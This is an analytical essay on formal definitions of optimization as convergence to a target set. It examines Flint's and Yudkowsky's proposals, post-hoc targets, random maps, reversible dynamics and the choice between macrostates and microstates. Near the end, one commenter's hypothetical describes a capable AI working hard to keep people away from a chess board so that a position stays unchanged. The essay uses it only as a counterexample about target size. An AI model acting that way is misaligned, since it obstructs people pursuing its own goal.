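# Choosing the target set when optimization is defined as convergence

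## What does it mean to define optimization as convergence on a target?

In computer science, an optimization problem consists of an objective function, which scores every candidate solution, and a feasible region, the set of candidates to search. An optimization algorithm is a program that finds the candidate with the best score, or one close to it. Engineers use "optimization" more loosely, for improving a factory or a bridge until it serves its purpose. In both uses, someone decides what counts as good before the work begins.

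Other processes look like optimization although nobody involved has chosen an objective. A tree grows towards its full size, and keeps growing if a gardener cuts off a branch. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. To cover these cases along with the algorithms and the factories, some writers define optimization purely by what a system does over time. They count a system as optimizing if it moves from a wide range of starting states into a small set of end states, called the target, and still gets there when something disturbs it. These definitions leave open who picks the target and under what rules. This matters a good deal, because an analyst who may draw the target around wherever a system ended up can make almost anything look like an optimizer.

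### Flint's definition

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimizing system if it tends to evolve towards one of a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, and keeps that tendency, with the same targets, despite perturbations. The definition uses four terms:

- The *configuration space* is the set of all states that a description allows the system to be in.
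- The *target configuration set*, or target, is the set of states towards which the system evolves.
- The *basin of attraction*, or basin, is the set of starting states from which it does so.
- A *perturbation* is a change that someone or something outside makes to the system's state or rules while it is running.

One of Flint's examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The basin contains every arrangement of materials and healthy builders, and the target contains the arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint stands in the chamber. If a visitor pulls down a wall, the builders rebuild it. If the visitor scrambles the builders' atoms, no house appears, because the system has left its basin. Flint treats the builders and the house as one system and does not look for a separate part that does the optimizing. He notes that his target is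 very close to what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor, a set that trajectories from surrounding states approach and do not leave.

His most exact example is a short program that uses gradient descent to compute the square root of two. The program minimizes the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1.0, then repeatedly computes the function's slope at the current estimate, 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of that slope. At 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program stops when the slope's magnitude is less than one hundred-millionth, at about 1.41421356.

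Suppose someone opens a debugger halfway through and overwrites the estimate with 10. The next step takes it to 6.08, the one after that to 5.23, and the program eventually returns to the same answer. Most software does not recover like this. As Flint points out, overwriting a variable that a web server is using will probably crash it or produce a wrong result. In his terms, the configuration space of the square-root program is the range of values the estimate can take, the target is the single value √2, and the perturbation is the overwriting.

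That leaves the basin, which Flint describes as every number the computer can represent. The arithmetic of his own code gives something narrower. Practically every start between 0 and about 15.9 does lead to √2. But if the intruder with the debugger types in −3, the program settles on −1.41421356, whose square is also two. A start at exactly zero never moves, since the slope there is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate runs off towards infinity. (Between 15.9 and 22.4 it jumps across zero at least once and can end at either root.)

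This small slip doesn't affect the point about overwriting, but it shows how much freedom the definition leaves in choosing the basin and target, because there are two ways to repair the example. We can keep the target at √2 and shrink the basin to the positive starts below 15.9, or we can include the negative starts as well and enlarge the target to contain both roots. The program counts as an optimizing system either way, and the definition favours neither repair. Someone who wanted a square root in order to cut a plank would choose the first, but that reason comes from their purpose and not from the definition.

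### Yudkowsky's measure

An older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), quantifies optimization by how small a target a process has hit relative to the space of possible outcomes. This requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a *measure*, which assigns a size to sets of states, such as a count, a volume or a probability. Yudkowsky calculates what share of the whole space is made up of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached. A smaller share means more optimization. The shares quickly become tiny (a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would not yield a play as good as Shakespeare's), so he takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the share and reports the result in bits.

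*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes, in which the process reaches the second best. Two of the eight outcomes, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the process achieves −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of optimization. The best outcome would have given 3 bits and the worst 0.

Plain counting treats the eight outcomes as equally likely. Yudkowsky means the measure to describe how probable things would be in the absence of optimization, and those probabilities make up the *default distribution*. The measure then reads:

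optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

Reaching the second-best outcome counts as only 1 bit of optimization if one of the two best outcomes would have happened anyway half the time, but as 6 bits if one of them would have happened once in 64 tries.

The ranking matters just as much as the probabilities. With all eight outcomes equally likely again, turn the ranking upside down, and the outcome that was second best becomes seventh best. Seven eighths of the space is now at least as good, and the score falls to 0.19 bits, although the process has done exactly what it did before. A ranking that puts the same outcome first raises the score to 3 bits. So the number describes an outcome together with a ranking, and somebody has to supply the ranking. Yudkowsky raises the difficulty himself: if thirty coin flips produce a random-looking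 string, how does anyone know that no mind wanted that very string? (His answer is that a supposed goal has to pay for itself by shortening the description of what happens.)

The ranking also doesn't have to be anybody's preference. *Order-theoretic optimization* defines optimization as movement up an ordering of states and warns against assuming that the system contains someone for whom higher states are better. A ball rolling downhill moves up the ordering "lower is better" without wanting anything. This makes the idea apply more widely, but it also removes one natural way to find the ordering, asking the agent. *Mathematical measures of optimization power* quotes a wording of Yudkowsky's that allows the ordering to be "implicit or explicit", and an observer has to infer an implicit ordering.

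Yudkowsky's measure involves a target set, as Flint's definition does. Flint takes the target as given, whereas Yudkowsky starts with a ranking, which together with an outcome picks out the set of everything at least as good as what happened. Yudkowsky then looks at one final state and asks how improbable it was. Flint's definition depends instead on where the system would have gone from other starting states and after interference. Suppose someone wants to win a lottery at odds of one in a million, and does. The outcome scores about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but there is no optimizing system on Flint's definition, because a slightly different spin of the drum would have produced a different winner.

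### A score for convergence

Flint does not reduce his definition to a single number. He suggests asking along how many dimensions, and how strongly, a system can be disturbed before it misses its target. He also suggests asking whether a tiny change would send it just as reliably to a different target. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) restates his ideas for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that a fixed rule updates step by step. It too does not settle on a way to measure the size of a set, listing several candidates without identifying one as clearly correct.

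Once an analyst has settled on some measure, however, a score in Yudkowsky's units is easy to write down:

convergence score = log₂ (size of the basin ÷ size of the target)

A simple system has sixteen states, the whole numbers from 0 to 15, and at each step it halves the number and drops any remainder. From 13 it goes to 6, then 3, 1 and 0, where it stays. Every start leads to 0 within four steps. With 0 as the target and each state counting equally, the basin has sixteen members and the target has one, so the score is log₂(16/1) = 4 bits. The system also recovers from disturbance, because if someone replaces the number with another between 0 and 15, it still reaches 0. It is an optimizing system by Flint's definition.

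Getting to 4 bits took seven decisions that are not part of the halving rule. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| The analyst's choice | A different decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables | Track a second digit, 0 or 1, that the rule resets to 0 at every step | 5 bits |
| System boundary | Include the on/off switch of the machine that does the halving | 3.09 bits |
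| Basin | Consider only starts from 0 to 7 | 3 bits |
| Target | Accept either 0 or 1 | 3 bits |
| Measure | Give state 0 half of the total probability | 1 bit |
| Time horizon | Stop after two steps | 2 bits |
| Perturbations | Let someone put the number back to 15 after every third step | The system never settles at 0 |

The second row includes the switch, so there are 32 states. All 16 states with the switch on lead to 0, as does the one state where the machine is off and the number is already 0. The basin therefore has 17 states, and the target has 2.

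Some of these decisions come with guidance. On variables and boundaries, Flint insists that the analyst study a complete physical system. For a computer running gradient descent, he takes the configurations to be arrangements of the computer's atoms. The basin is every arrangement in which a working machine is running the algorithm, and the target is every arrangement in which its memory holds the answer. This requirement rules out studying an inert fragment while something outside it does the optimizing, but it does not settle where the complete system ends. In his tree example, Flint seals off a block of soil and air a hundred metres on each side, "for the sake of concreteness".

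*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines the basin as the largest set of surroundings from which a pattern reaches its target. The analyst still chooses the target and the range of surroundings to consider, but those choices determine the basin, so the choice of target matters more.

*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes that calling the basin "larger" and the target "smaller" implicitly assumes that all configurations are equally likely.

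The time horizon matters because, as Flint concedes, each of his physical examples would eventually use up its power source and decay into a uniform gas if left sealed. He suggests either assuming an outside power supply or adding "up to time T" to the definition, in which case the analyst has to choose T. A related question is whether the system has to stay in the target or only pass through it. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* distinguishes *achieving* a target, which means being in it at some step, from *fixing* it, which means being in it at every step from some point on. In the halving system, starts at 5, 10 and 11 all achieve the target {5}, for a score of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. None of them fixes it, because the next step takes 5 to 2. Achieving and fixing are equivalent for targets that the system cannot leave once inside, and these targets best fit the idea of convergence.

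Flint expects a system to withstand some perturbations and not others. His ball in the valley recovers from a push, but it stops rolling if somebody turns it into a cube. He says a system can qualify as optimizing without being robust in every dimension, and he sets no minimum beyond some robustness.

Flint's definition gives the least guidance on choosing the target. He requires the target to be small compared with the basin and stable, meaning that the system keeps heading for the same set after a disturbance. A proposed target has to meet these conditions, but the definition contains no rule for proposing one. This gap is hard to notice in most of his examples because a reader would have named the targets without seeing the system run, such as a house that matches its blueprint, a full-grown tree, or a healthy bank balance. The 0 in the halving system, however, came from running the rule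 and looking at where the numbers went. That makes it a *post-hoc target*, one that the analyst chooses by looking at where the system ended up. It still meets both of Flint's conditions, and an analyst could choose a target the same way for any other system.

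## How can any system be given a target after the fact?

The crudest post-hoc target is the exact state in which a single run ended. Suppose someone shuffles a deck of cards, and an analyst then looks at the resulting order and ranks it above all others. The deck has 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷. If every order is equally likely by default, the shuffle scores log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, on Yudkowsky's measure. Any other shuffle would have scored the same, because the analyst would have ranked that order first instead.

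Kloumann and Tygert (2020) give the general recipe in a footnote to *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*. Anything maximizes the function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for every other possibility. They mention this only to set it aside, since nobody could use such a function to optimize anything. *Defining optimization*, a research group's list of hard cases for a formal definition, includes the same construction and compares it with the argument that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. The group doesn't see it as a serious challenge but expects a good definition to resolve it. The problem is *trivial optimization*, attributing optimization on grounds that every or nearly every system would satisfy.

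The score reaches 226 bits only because the analyst chose the ranking after the shuffle. If the analyst fixes a ranking before a fair shuffle, the score averages about 1.4 bits, and half of all shuffles score less than one bit.

This first construction works against Yudkowsky's measure but not against Flint's definition, which requires convergence from many starts. A fixed sequence of cuts and riffles takes each starting order to a different final order. Only one starting order leads to the order on the table, so the basin and the target each have one member, and the convergence score is log₂(1/1) = 0 bits. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, applies the same requirement to a car that has driven itself across town once. She argues that the trip is not evidence of a goal unless the car has also reached the same destination from other places and through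 other traffic.

### Drawing the target around everywhere the system went

A more careful analyst looks at many runs. Take any set of starting states B, let the system run until time t, and write f_t(x) for the state that the start x has led to by then. The analyst now defines the target as the collection of all these states:

T = { f_t(x) : x in B }

Every start in B leads into T at time t, and there is nothing to check, because T is simply the list of places where those starts lead. The statement "the system evolves from B into T" is therefore true of every deterministic system, for any B and any t. If B is the whole configuration space, the system also stays in T from then on. (Any state it can reach in t + 1 steps it can also reach in t steps, by starting one step further along.)

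The construction doesn't fix the size of T. Each starting state leads to exactly one state, so T can't have more members than B, and it has fewer only if some starting states lead to the same state. In the halving system, sixteen states become eight after one step, then four, two and one, so the post-hoc target gives 1, 2, 3 and finally 4 bits.

Even a rule picked at random does this. Take a million states and choose a successor for each one at random from the same million, with repeats allowed. The result is a fixed rule that nobody designed for a purpose. The chance that a given state is not the successor of any state is about 1/e, or 37%, so after one step only about 632,000 states can still be occupied. After ten steps, about 158,000 remain. The shrinking stops when only the *recurrent* states are left. These are the states that lie on a cycle, so the system keeps returning to them.

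We can work out how many there are. A state is recurrent if the path that starts from it comes back to it before running into any other state already on the path. With N states, the chance that the path visits k − 1 fresh states and then returns on step k is

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (k − 1)/N) × 1/N

Adding this up over all k, and multiplying by the N states that the path could have started from, gives the average number of recurrent states. For large N the product of the brackets is close to e^(−k²/2N), and the sum is close to the area under that curve, which is √(πN/2). A million states have about 1,253 recurrent ones on average. (Flajolet and Odlyzko (1990), in *Random Mapping Statistics*, analyse maps of this kind in general.)

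A map with 1,253 recurrent states scores log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 1,253), or about 9.6 bits, with no purpose at all. That is more than double the score of the halving system. Larger spaces do better still, because the score is roughly half the number of bits it takes to name a state. On a trillion states it comes to about 19.6 bits. The recurrent states have nothing in common except that the rule ends up among them, which makes this a *gerrymandered target*, one whose boundary the analyst has drawn to fit the outcome. (Listing 1,253 arbitrary states out of a million would take nearly 14,000 bits, a cost that the score leaves out.)

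The random map at least supplies a baseline. *Mapping the Discrete Logarithm* (Cloutier, 2005) takes a rule from cryptography, which sends a number *a* to the remainder when gᵃ is divided by n, and compares its cycles, and the tails that lead into them, with the values that random-map theory predicts. Someone who claims that a million-state system converges could make a similar comparison, since a random map of that size would score about 9.6 bits.

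W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, drew a much broader conclusion from the same shrinkage in *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962). He argued that deterministic systems generally go to equilibrium and that most of their states are not equilibria, so they pass from a larger set of states to a smaller one. He saw this as a form of selection, in which the surviving forms are those adapted to the rest of the system. One of his examples is a computer memory full of digits. The machine repeatedly multiplies two of them and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. An even digit times any other digit gives a product ending in an even digit, so even digits gradually replace the odd ones. Any zeros then replace the other even digits in the same way.

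Ashby took this as an account of how life and intelligence arise. That is hard to accept, at least without a further condition, because the random map selects in exactly his sense and produces only 1,253 arbitrary states. His premise that systems go to equilibrium also has exceptions, including the laws of mechanics.

### When nothing shrinks

Under *reversible dynamics*, different states never merge, so the present state determines the past. If B is finite, T then has exactly as many members as B, however long the system runs. The system still evolves from B into T by definition, but the score is log₂(1) = 0 bits.

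Counting points doesn't help with continuous variables, because a region contains infinitely many of them. Reversibility alone doesn't guarantee that a region keeps its size either. For example, a rule that halves every point's distance from zero never merges two points, but it halves the length of any interval.

Mechanics without friction has a stronger property. Physicists describe such a system by its positions q and momenta p, and its energy H, written as a function of both, determines how they change:

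dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which a small region of states expands is the rate at which dq/dt grows with q plus the rate at which dp/dt grows with p. This sum is ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, which is zero, and the same cancellation happens for every pair of position and momentum. A region of states can therefore stretch and fold as the system runs, but its volume never changes, a result known as Liouville's theorem. So if the analyst measures size by volume and tracks every position and momentum, T is always as large as B.

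Some results in dynamical systems theory can seem to give every system a target. John Milnor's paper *On the concept of attractor* (1985) defines an attractor as a closed set that meets two conditions. First, the starting points whose trajectories approach the set must have positive measure, meaning they take up some volume. Second, no smaller closed set may attract the same starting points, ignoring differences of measure zero. On this definition, every continuous rule on a compact manifold (roughly, a smooth space of finite extent, such as the surface of a sphere) has at least one attractor, such as the smallest closed set that almost every trajectory approaches.

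However, the result doesn't guarantee that this set is smaller than the whole space. If a rule leaves every point of a sphere where it is, the smallest closed set that almost every trajectory approaches is the entire sphere. (Any disc drawn on the sphere is an attractor too, with itself as its basin.) The smallest such set is also the whole space for every rule that preserves volume, because almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its start again and again. Milnor's guarantee holds in all these cases but is uninformative, because the attractor it provides is the whole space and scores 0 bits.

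Charles Conley's 1978 theorem provides something closer to an objective. For any continuous flow on a compact space, there is a continuous function of the state that decreases along every trajectory outside what Conley called the chain recurrent set and stays constant along each trajectory inside it. A state belongs to this set if the system could leave it and return with the help of occasional nudges, however small we require the nudges to be.

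Finite systems have an elementary version of Conley's function, the number of steps left until the system reaches a recurrent state. In the random map, this count falls by one at every step until it reaches zero, so even the random map "minimizes" something. In a finite reversible system, every state is recurrent, so the count is zero everywhere. Likewise, if a flow preserves volume on a connected compact space, every state is chain recurrent and Conley's function must be constant, so it ranks no state above any other.

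### Passing through the target

Reversible systems can still score high if they only have to visit the target. A counter that runs from 0 to 999 and then begins again will show 0 within 999 steps of any start. The basin has a thousand members and the target has one, so the score is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The score would be the same with 617 as the target. If the counter has to stay in the target, the only possible target is the full set of a thousand readings, which gives a score of zero.

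A system in which no states merge can still produce 10 bits of convergence. Suppose there are a thousand copies of the counter, each starting at a different reading. At every moment, the copies together still show all thousand readings. They all "arrive" at 0 only because the analyst stops watching each copy when it shows 0, which happens at a different time for each.

The same trick works on a much larger scale in *ergodic* systems, where a typical trajectory divides its time among the regions of the state space in proportion to their size. An analyst can name any region, however small, and almost every starting point will eventually lead there. *Defining optimization* says that ergodic systems in a sense can't optimize, because their trajectories eventually spread out over the whole space, and that what looks like optimization in them may be temporary. This is compatible with the trick,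 since a trajectory can visit a target without staying there.

### Leaving variables out

An analyst can also find convergence in a reversible system by following only the variables whose spread shrinks. Suppose a machine holds two whole numbers from 0 to 15 and swaps them. The first can start at any value, but the second always starts at 0, so the first always ends at 0. An analyst who follows only the first number sees sixteen starting states end in one, for a score of 4 bits. The machine as a whole still ends in sixteen different states, because the second number now holds the first number's original value.

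This is *coarse-graining*, which means grouping many detailed states (microstates) into one broader state (a macrostate). The analyst ignores the second number and so treats all states with the same first number as one.

The ignored variable doesn't have to belong to a separate object. A frictionless hill can be shaped so that a ball near the top accelerates away from the top in proportion to its distance, at one metre per second per second when it is one metre away. If x is the ball's distance from the top in metres and v is its outward speed in metres per second, then v + x grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every second, while v − x shrinks by the same factor. A ball released at rest ten centimetres from the top is 1.007 metres away three seconds later and moving at 1.002 metres per second.

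The stretching and squeezing cancel out, as Liouville's theorem requires. But an analyst who records only v − x will find that it approaches zero from every starting point on the hill. They could then report that a ball falling off a hilltop is optimizing to make its speed match its distance from the top.

Samengo bases a general theory of goals on this kind of choice. She defines goal-directed behaviour as behaviour in which many initial states lead to few final ones, so the system's entropy (a measure of how widely it is spread over its possible states) has to fall. She then argues the converse, that wherever a subsystem's entropy falls, an observer can ascribe a goal to it. The goal is the restricted set of values that the variables take at the end. This is the same method as the one for T, but Samengo offers it as an account of what goals are, not as an objection to such an account.

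Her account has to deal with the fact that the laws of physics are reversible. If an observer specified the state of every particle in the universe, the entropy would be zero and stay zero, and the observer would find no goals. So when a subsystem seems to lose information about where it started, that information must have moved outside the boundary the observer has drawn.

Samengo's main example is the thought experiment Maxwell's demon. Two chambers of gas share a small door, and a demon opens it only for molecules coming from the right. All the gas eventually ends up on the left, wherever the molecules began. Samengo considers it "rather accurate" to say that the gas wants to shrink. But the demon has to record where each molecule came from, and if the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the entropy stays constant. If there are a hundred molecules and we track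 only which chamber each is in, the gas goes from 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements to one. Its entropy falls by 100 bits, and the demon's memory has to hold those 100 bits.

The demon also needs a memory that is blank at the start, just as the swapping machine needs a 0 in second place. If the second number can start at any value, the machine has 256 possible starts, and the first number is as spread out after the swap as before. The same holds for any finite reversible system when B is the whole configuration space. Every variable then takes the same values with the same frequencies at all times, so no choice of variables will produce convergence. The analyst therefore has to ignore part of the system and also restrict how it starts.

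According to Samengo, a subsystem that reaches its goal repeatedly needs a steady inflow of order and somewhere to put disorder. An animal cell, for example, takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. She calls such an exchange metabolism in a broad sense, whether or not the subsystem is alive.

In practice this condition is probably easy to meet, because an observer has so many subsystems to choose from. Samengo describes observers as searching all the subsets of a system's variables for one whose entropy falls, and thirty variables have more than a billion subsets. On her account, plants grow because people apply the word "plant" to the stuff that grows every spring and not to the dirt left on the ground every autumn. She says she would be very surprised by a universe in which no subsystem ever lost entropy, but she doesn't prove this expectation.

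### The systems that Flint excludes

Flint gives two physical examples of systems that do not optimize, but both count as optimizing systems if someone chooses a different target. The first is a billiard table with the balls in motion. If someone moves one ball a few inches, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint concludes that there is no set of configurations towards which the table evolves despite perturbations. The second is a satellite orbiting the Earth. A push puts it into a new orbit, and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

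A reader, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, suggests new targets for both the balls and the satellite. Without friction, and with perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep moving until they fell into the pockets, and they couldn't get out again, so the target is "all balls in pockets". This treats friction as a perturbation rather than as part of the table, and the reader concedes that some balls might settle into a repeating path that misses every pocket. Atmospheric drag and the pressure of sunlight gradually slow the satellite, so unless a push is strong enough to send it out of orbit altogether, it will eventually become scorched wreckage on the ground, and that is its target. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, its original orbit is also a good target.

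Flint's essay is inconsistent about the satellite. In a later passage on dynamical systems theory, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that loops stably through states all in its target set.

Another commenter pointed out a simpler target for the billiard table that leaves the physics unchanged, namely all balls at rest. Practically every starting state leads there, and the balls still come to rest after a nudge. This target also scores very well. Suppose we record each ball's velocity as two components and distinguish a hundred values of each. Sixteen balls then have 100³² possible combinations of velocities, and only one of them has every ball at rest. Even with no restriction on where the balls stop, the score is about 213 bits.

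Flint accepted this case and said the table qualifies in the same way as a ball rolling down a hill. But the result depends on leaving variables out. A third commenter noted that the balls' energy ends up as heat, in the microscopic vibrations of the balls and the table, where there are vastly more ways to distribute it. An analyst who tracked every atom would therefore see no shrinkage.

The commenter who suggested "all balls at rest" also asked about a leaf, which decomposes into dirt from almost any initial condition. Flint replied that decomposition increases entropy and that most configurations of the leaf's matter are high-entropy ones, so the target is nearly as big as the whole configuration space and the leaf doesn't qualify. The commenter then offered a leaf turning yellow in the sun, a knife that gets duller with use, and a spaceship leaving the Earth. They also gave a recipe for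 more examples, which is to find any way a system tends to differ when it is old and call that its target. Flint's reply works well for dirt, but it is less clear that it applies to yellowness, because whether the yellow configurations fill most of the space depends on how the analyst describes and measures the leaf.

Another commenter asked whether placing a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimizes for having a really big black hole there. Flint said yes, and added that a large planet pulling in smaller ones would also qualify. He conceded that his definition is therefore not yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization* likewise tends to accept that attractors are optimizers, and regards agents as the more interesting class. *A new definition of optimizer* criticizes this breadth because it makes toasters count as optimizers under Flint's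 definition.

Flint himself raised the problem of after-the-fact choices, but against a proposal from some commenters to replace the target set with a ranking of states. They wanted this partly to cover cases like a person who wants to travel as fast as possible and has no final state to reach. Flint answered that every system would then be an optimizing system, because one can always find some ranking that explains what it does. A commenter offered a rock in a box, in an otherwise empty universe, as a counterexample. The rock stays wherever it is put, so the only ranking that fits rates all states equally. Flint agreed, and compared this to a target set that contains every configuration, which represents zero optimization.

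His worry applies equally to target sets, because a target set is a ranking with two levels, inside and outside. The analyst can construct T for any deterministic system, including the rock. The rock scores zero only because its T is as large as the set of starts, whereas the random map's T is about 800 times smaller.

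## Does requiring a small target rule out arbitrary ones?

Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin. This excludes some systems that few people would call optimizers, such as a bottle with its cap on. The cap keeps the water in, and there are far fewer arrangements of water molecules inside the bottle than in the whole room. A definition based only on how special the outcome is would therefore count the cap as an optimizer. Filan used this example to argue against such definitions in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, and gave Abram Demski much of the credit for it.

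In Flint's analysis, the water ends up inside the bottle only if it started there. The target is therefore the same set as the basin, and the score is log₂(1) = 0 bits. Flint adds that a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He regards this as the same point, because if stray molecules did return, the basin would be larger than the target.

Flint excludes the universe as a whole on similar grounds. The second law of thermodynamics implies that matter and energy gradually spread out until the universe reaches maximum entropy, so we could call the maximum-entropy configurations its target. But almost all possible configurations are already at or near maximum entropy, and only an astronomically small fraction contain things like stars and galaxies. Because the target nearly fills the basin, he concludes that the universe is at best an "extremely weak" optimizing system.

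### Redrawing the basin

The reader who found new targets for the billiard balls and the satellite also saw no reason why the capped bottle's basin couldn't include molecules anywhere in a sealed room. Suppose the cap lets molecules into the bottle but not out. Every molecule outside the bottle will eventually hit the cap, go through and stay inside. If the bottle takes up a thousandth of the room, each molecule contributes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and a hundred molecules score about 1,000 bits. On Flint's narrower basin, the same bottle scores zero, although it behaves the same way.

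(As described, this cap is Maxwell's demon without a memory, so no real material could do the job unaided. But Flint agrees that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in a central area would be an optimizing system.)

This problem seems fixable. The reader suggests that every proper description should have a basin larger than its target. Whether the system gets from the basin to the target then depends on its behaviour, and with an ordinary cap it doesn't get there. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* goes further by always taking the largest possible basin, so an analyst can't shrink the basin until it matches the target.

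A harder case for the size requirement is a system whose goal is to keep things as they are. One commenter imagines a highly capable AI that wants a chess set to stay in a particular position for as long as possible, but stops caring once anything disturbs the pieces. The AI might work very hard to keep people away from the board, but it never restores the position. Its basin is therefore no larger than its target, and it scores zero, like the bottle cap.

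### How small is small enough?

Flint sometimes writes of "a small set of target configurations", but his main definition only requires the target to be smaller than the basin, and he doesn't say by how much. Another commenter asks whether a system would still qualify if its target included every state but one in the configuration space. With sixteen states, such a target scores log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits.

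The reader with the one-way cap would accept cases like this. She thinks a system's behaviour should decide whether it is a strong optimizer, regardless of the relative sizes of its basin and target. In her view, a system that gets nearly everything in its basin into its target qualifies, and the universe is an example.

If the target only has to be smaller than the basin, almost every rule qualifies. When the basin is the whole space, the post-hoc target is smaller after one step unless the rule never sends two states to the same next state. With sixteen states, only 16! of the 16¹⁶ possible rules keep all states separate in this way, or about one in 880,000.

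A higher threshold helps only up to a certain number of states, because the random map's score grows with that number. The score reaches 20 bits at about 1.7 trillion states, a small number for a physical system, since forty-one on/off switches have more possible settings.

### One ball, many scores

Any threshold also needs a way to measure size. Suppose a ball settles at the bottom of a valley one metre across. If we define the bottom as the middle millimetre, the target is a thousandth of the basin and the score is about 10 bits, but the score rises to about 20 bits if we define it as the middle micrometre. Flint's target is the exact lowest point, which has no width, so the score is infinite.

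Counting the points in the target set and its basin doesn't help either. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes that a program for calculating square roots may converge to a small neighbourhood of the answer that has as many points as its basin, the set of all positive numbers. The program still seems to have done some optimization.

The ball's behaviour does limit how small a target an analyst can claim. If friction leaves the ball anywhere in the middle millimetre, it doesn't reliably reach the middle micrometre, and a claim of 20 bits is false. The limit can be looser in other systems. Near the square root of two, each step of Flint's gradient descent program shrinks the remaining error by about 1.6%, so every 43 steps halve the error and add another bit. If the basin is all starting points from 0 to 15.9, his stopping rule gives a score of about 34 bits. A tolerance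 a million times looser would have given about 14 bits.

Even with the target fixed at one millimetre, the score depends on which variable we use to measure the target. Suppose the valley is a parabola, so the ball's height above the bottom grows with the square of its distance from the middle. The middle millimetre covers a thousandth of the valley's width but only a millionth of its height. A ball that settles there scores 10 bits by position and 20 bits by height.

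The basin can also be enlarged without changing anything of interest. A commenter on Flint's essay proposed adding any number of dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. Adding 20 binary digits multiplies the number of starting states by 2²⁰ but leaves the target the same size, so the score rises by 20 bits. The halving system goes from 4 bits to 24. A counter that runs through its readings forever scores zero if it has to stay in its target, and the extra digits raise its score to 20 bits.

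The commenter also gave a more realistic example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 64 binary digits, the program scores 64 bits. If the variable takes up a megabyte of memory, the program scores about eight million bits, but it is hardly a better optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's measure, saying that it seemed to reflect mostly the size of the problem space. The measure also doesn't account for how many attempts a process needed.

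The commenter who proposed the dummy variables wondered whether a preference for simple configuration spaces would keep them out. Flint has another possible reply, since he insists on complete physical systems. Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that information like the old values of the digits in a real computer has to go somewhere else, such as into waste heat or another memory. If we track all of this, the dummy variables add nothing to the score, but a computer running the halving rule doesn't score anything either.

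### Counting macrostates or microstates

An analyst who coarse-grains a system also has to decide whether to count the macrostates or the microstates inside them.

A box holds 100 gas particles that wander freely between its left and right halves. A microstate lists which half each particle is in, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A macrostate gives only the number of particles on the left, from 0 to 100, so there are 101. The particles tend to spread out evenly, and we can choose "45 to 55 on the left" as the target. This target contains 11 of the 101 macrostates, for a score of log₂(101/11), or 3.2 bits. But it contains about 73% of the microstates, because there are far more ways to divide the particles evenly than to crowd them into one half. The score is therefore less than half a bit if we count microstates.

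| Particles on the left | Score by macrostates | Share of microstates | Score by microstates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 50 | 6.7 bits | 8% | 3.7 bits |
| 45 to 55 | 3.2 bits | 73% | 0.46 bits |
| 40 to 60 | 2.3 bits | 96% | 0.05 bits |

The difference between the two scores grows with more particles. With a million particles and a target of 49% to 51% of them on the left, the score is 5.6 bits if we count macrostates and zero to more than eighty decimal places if we count microstates.

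Another commenter's example is a metal bar that starts out hotter in some places than others and gradually reaches a uniform temperature. If we divide the bar into ten sections and measure each with a thermometer that has a hundred possible readings, there are 100¹⁰ combinations of readings, and in a hundred of them all ten sections agree. The score is log₂(100⁹), or about 60 bits. Thermometers with a thousand possible readings would raise it to about 90 bits. If we count microstates instead, the score is practically zero, because nearly every way of distributing a given amount of heat among the atoms leaves the sections at almost exactly the same temperature.

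The commenter preferred to count macrostates, because people care about these and naturally divide things up this way, and so regarded the universe as an extremely powerful but very slow optimizer. The commenter thought even Flint's "extremely weak" was too generous if microstates are counted instead. Each low-entropy microstate is as likely as any other, so there is no reason to leave it out of the target, and the target is then the same set as the basin.

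Flint excludes the universe by counting microstates, but the same count causes problems for systems he wants to include. One critic objected that no closed physical system can move into a smaller set of states, because entropy always increases. The critic's example was a sealed container of dirt, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, a growing mushroom should be one too. But a fungus releases heat as it grows, and the atoms can be arranged in far more ways as spent, slightly warmer soil with a mushroom in it than as fresh soil with spores. Using up one gram of sugar raises the entropy by roughly 5 × 10²⁴ bits, and each bit doubles the number of microstates. So if the basin runs from spores to a full-grown mushroom, the full-grown states make up almost all of it, and Flint excluded the universe for that same reason.

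Flint avoids this result for the tree by comparing full-grown trees with all possible arrangements of the atoms in the chamber, most of which are a uniform gas. Trees are a tiny fraction of those arrangements, but the definition compares the target with the basin, and a uniform gas is outside the basin because it won't grow into a tree. To classify the mushroom as an optimizing system and exclude the universe, Flint would need a reason to count macrostates in one case and microstates in the other.

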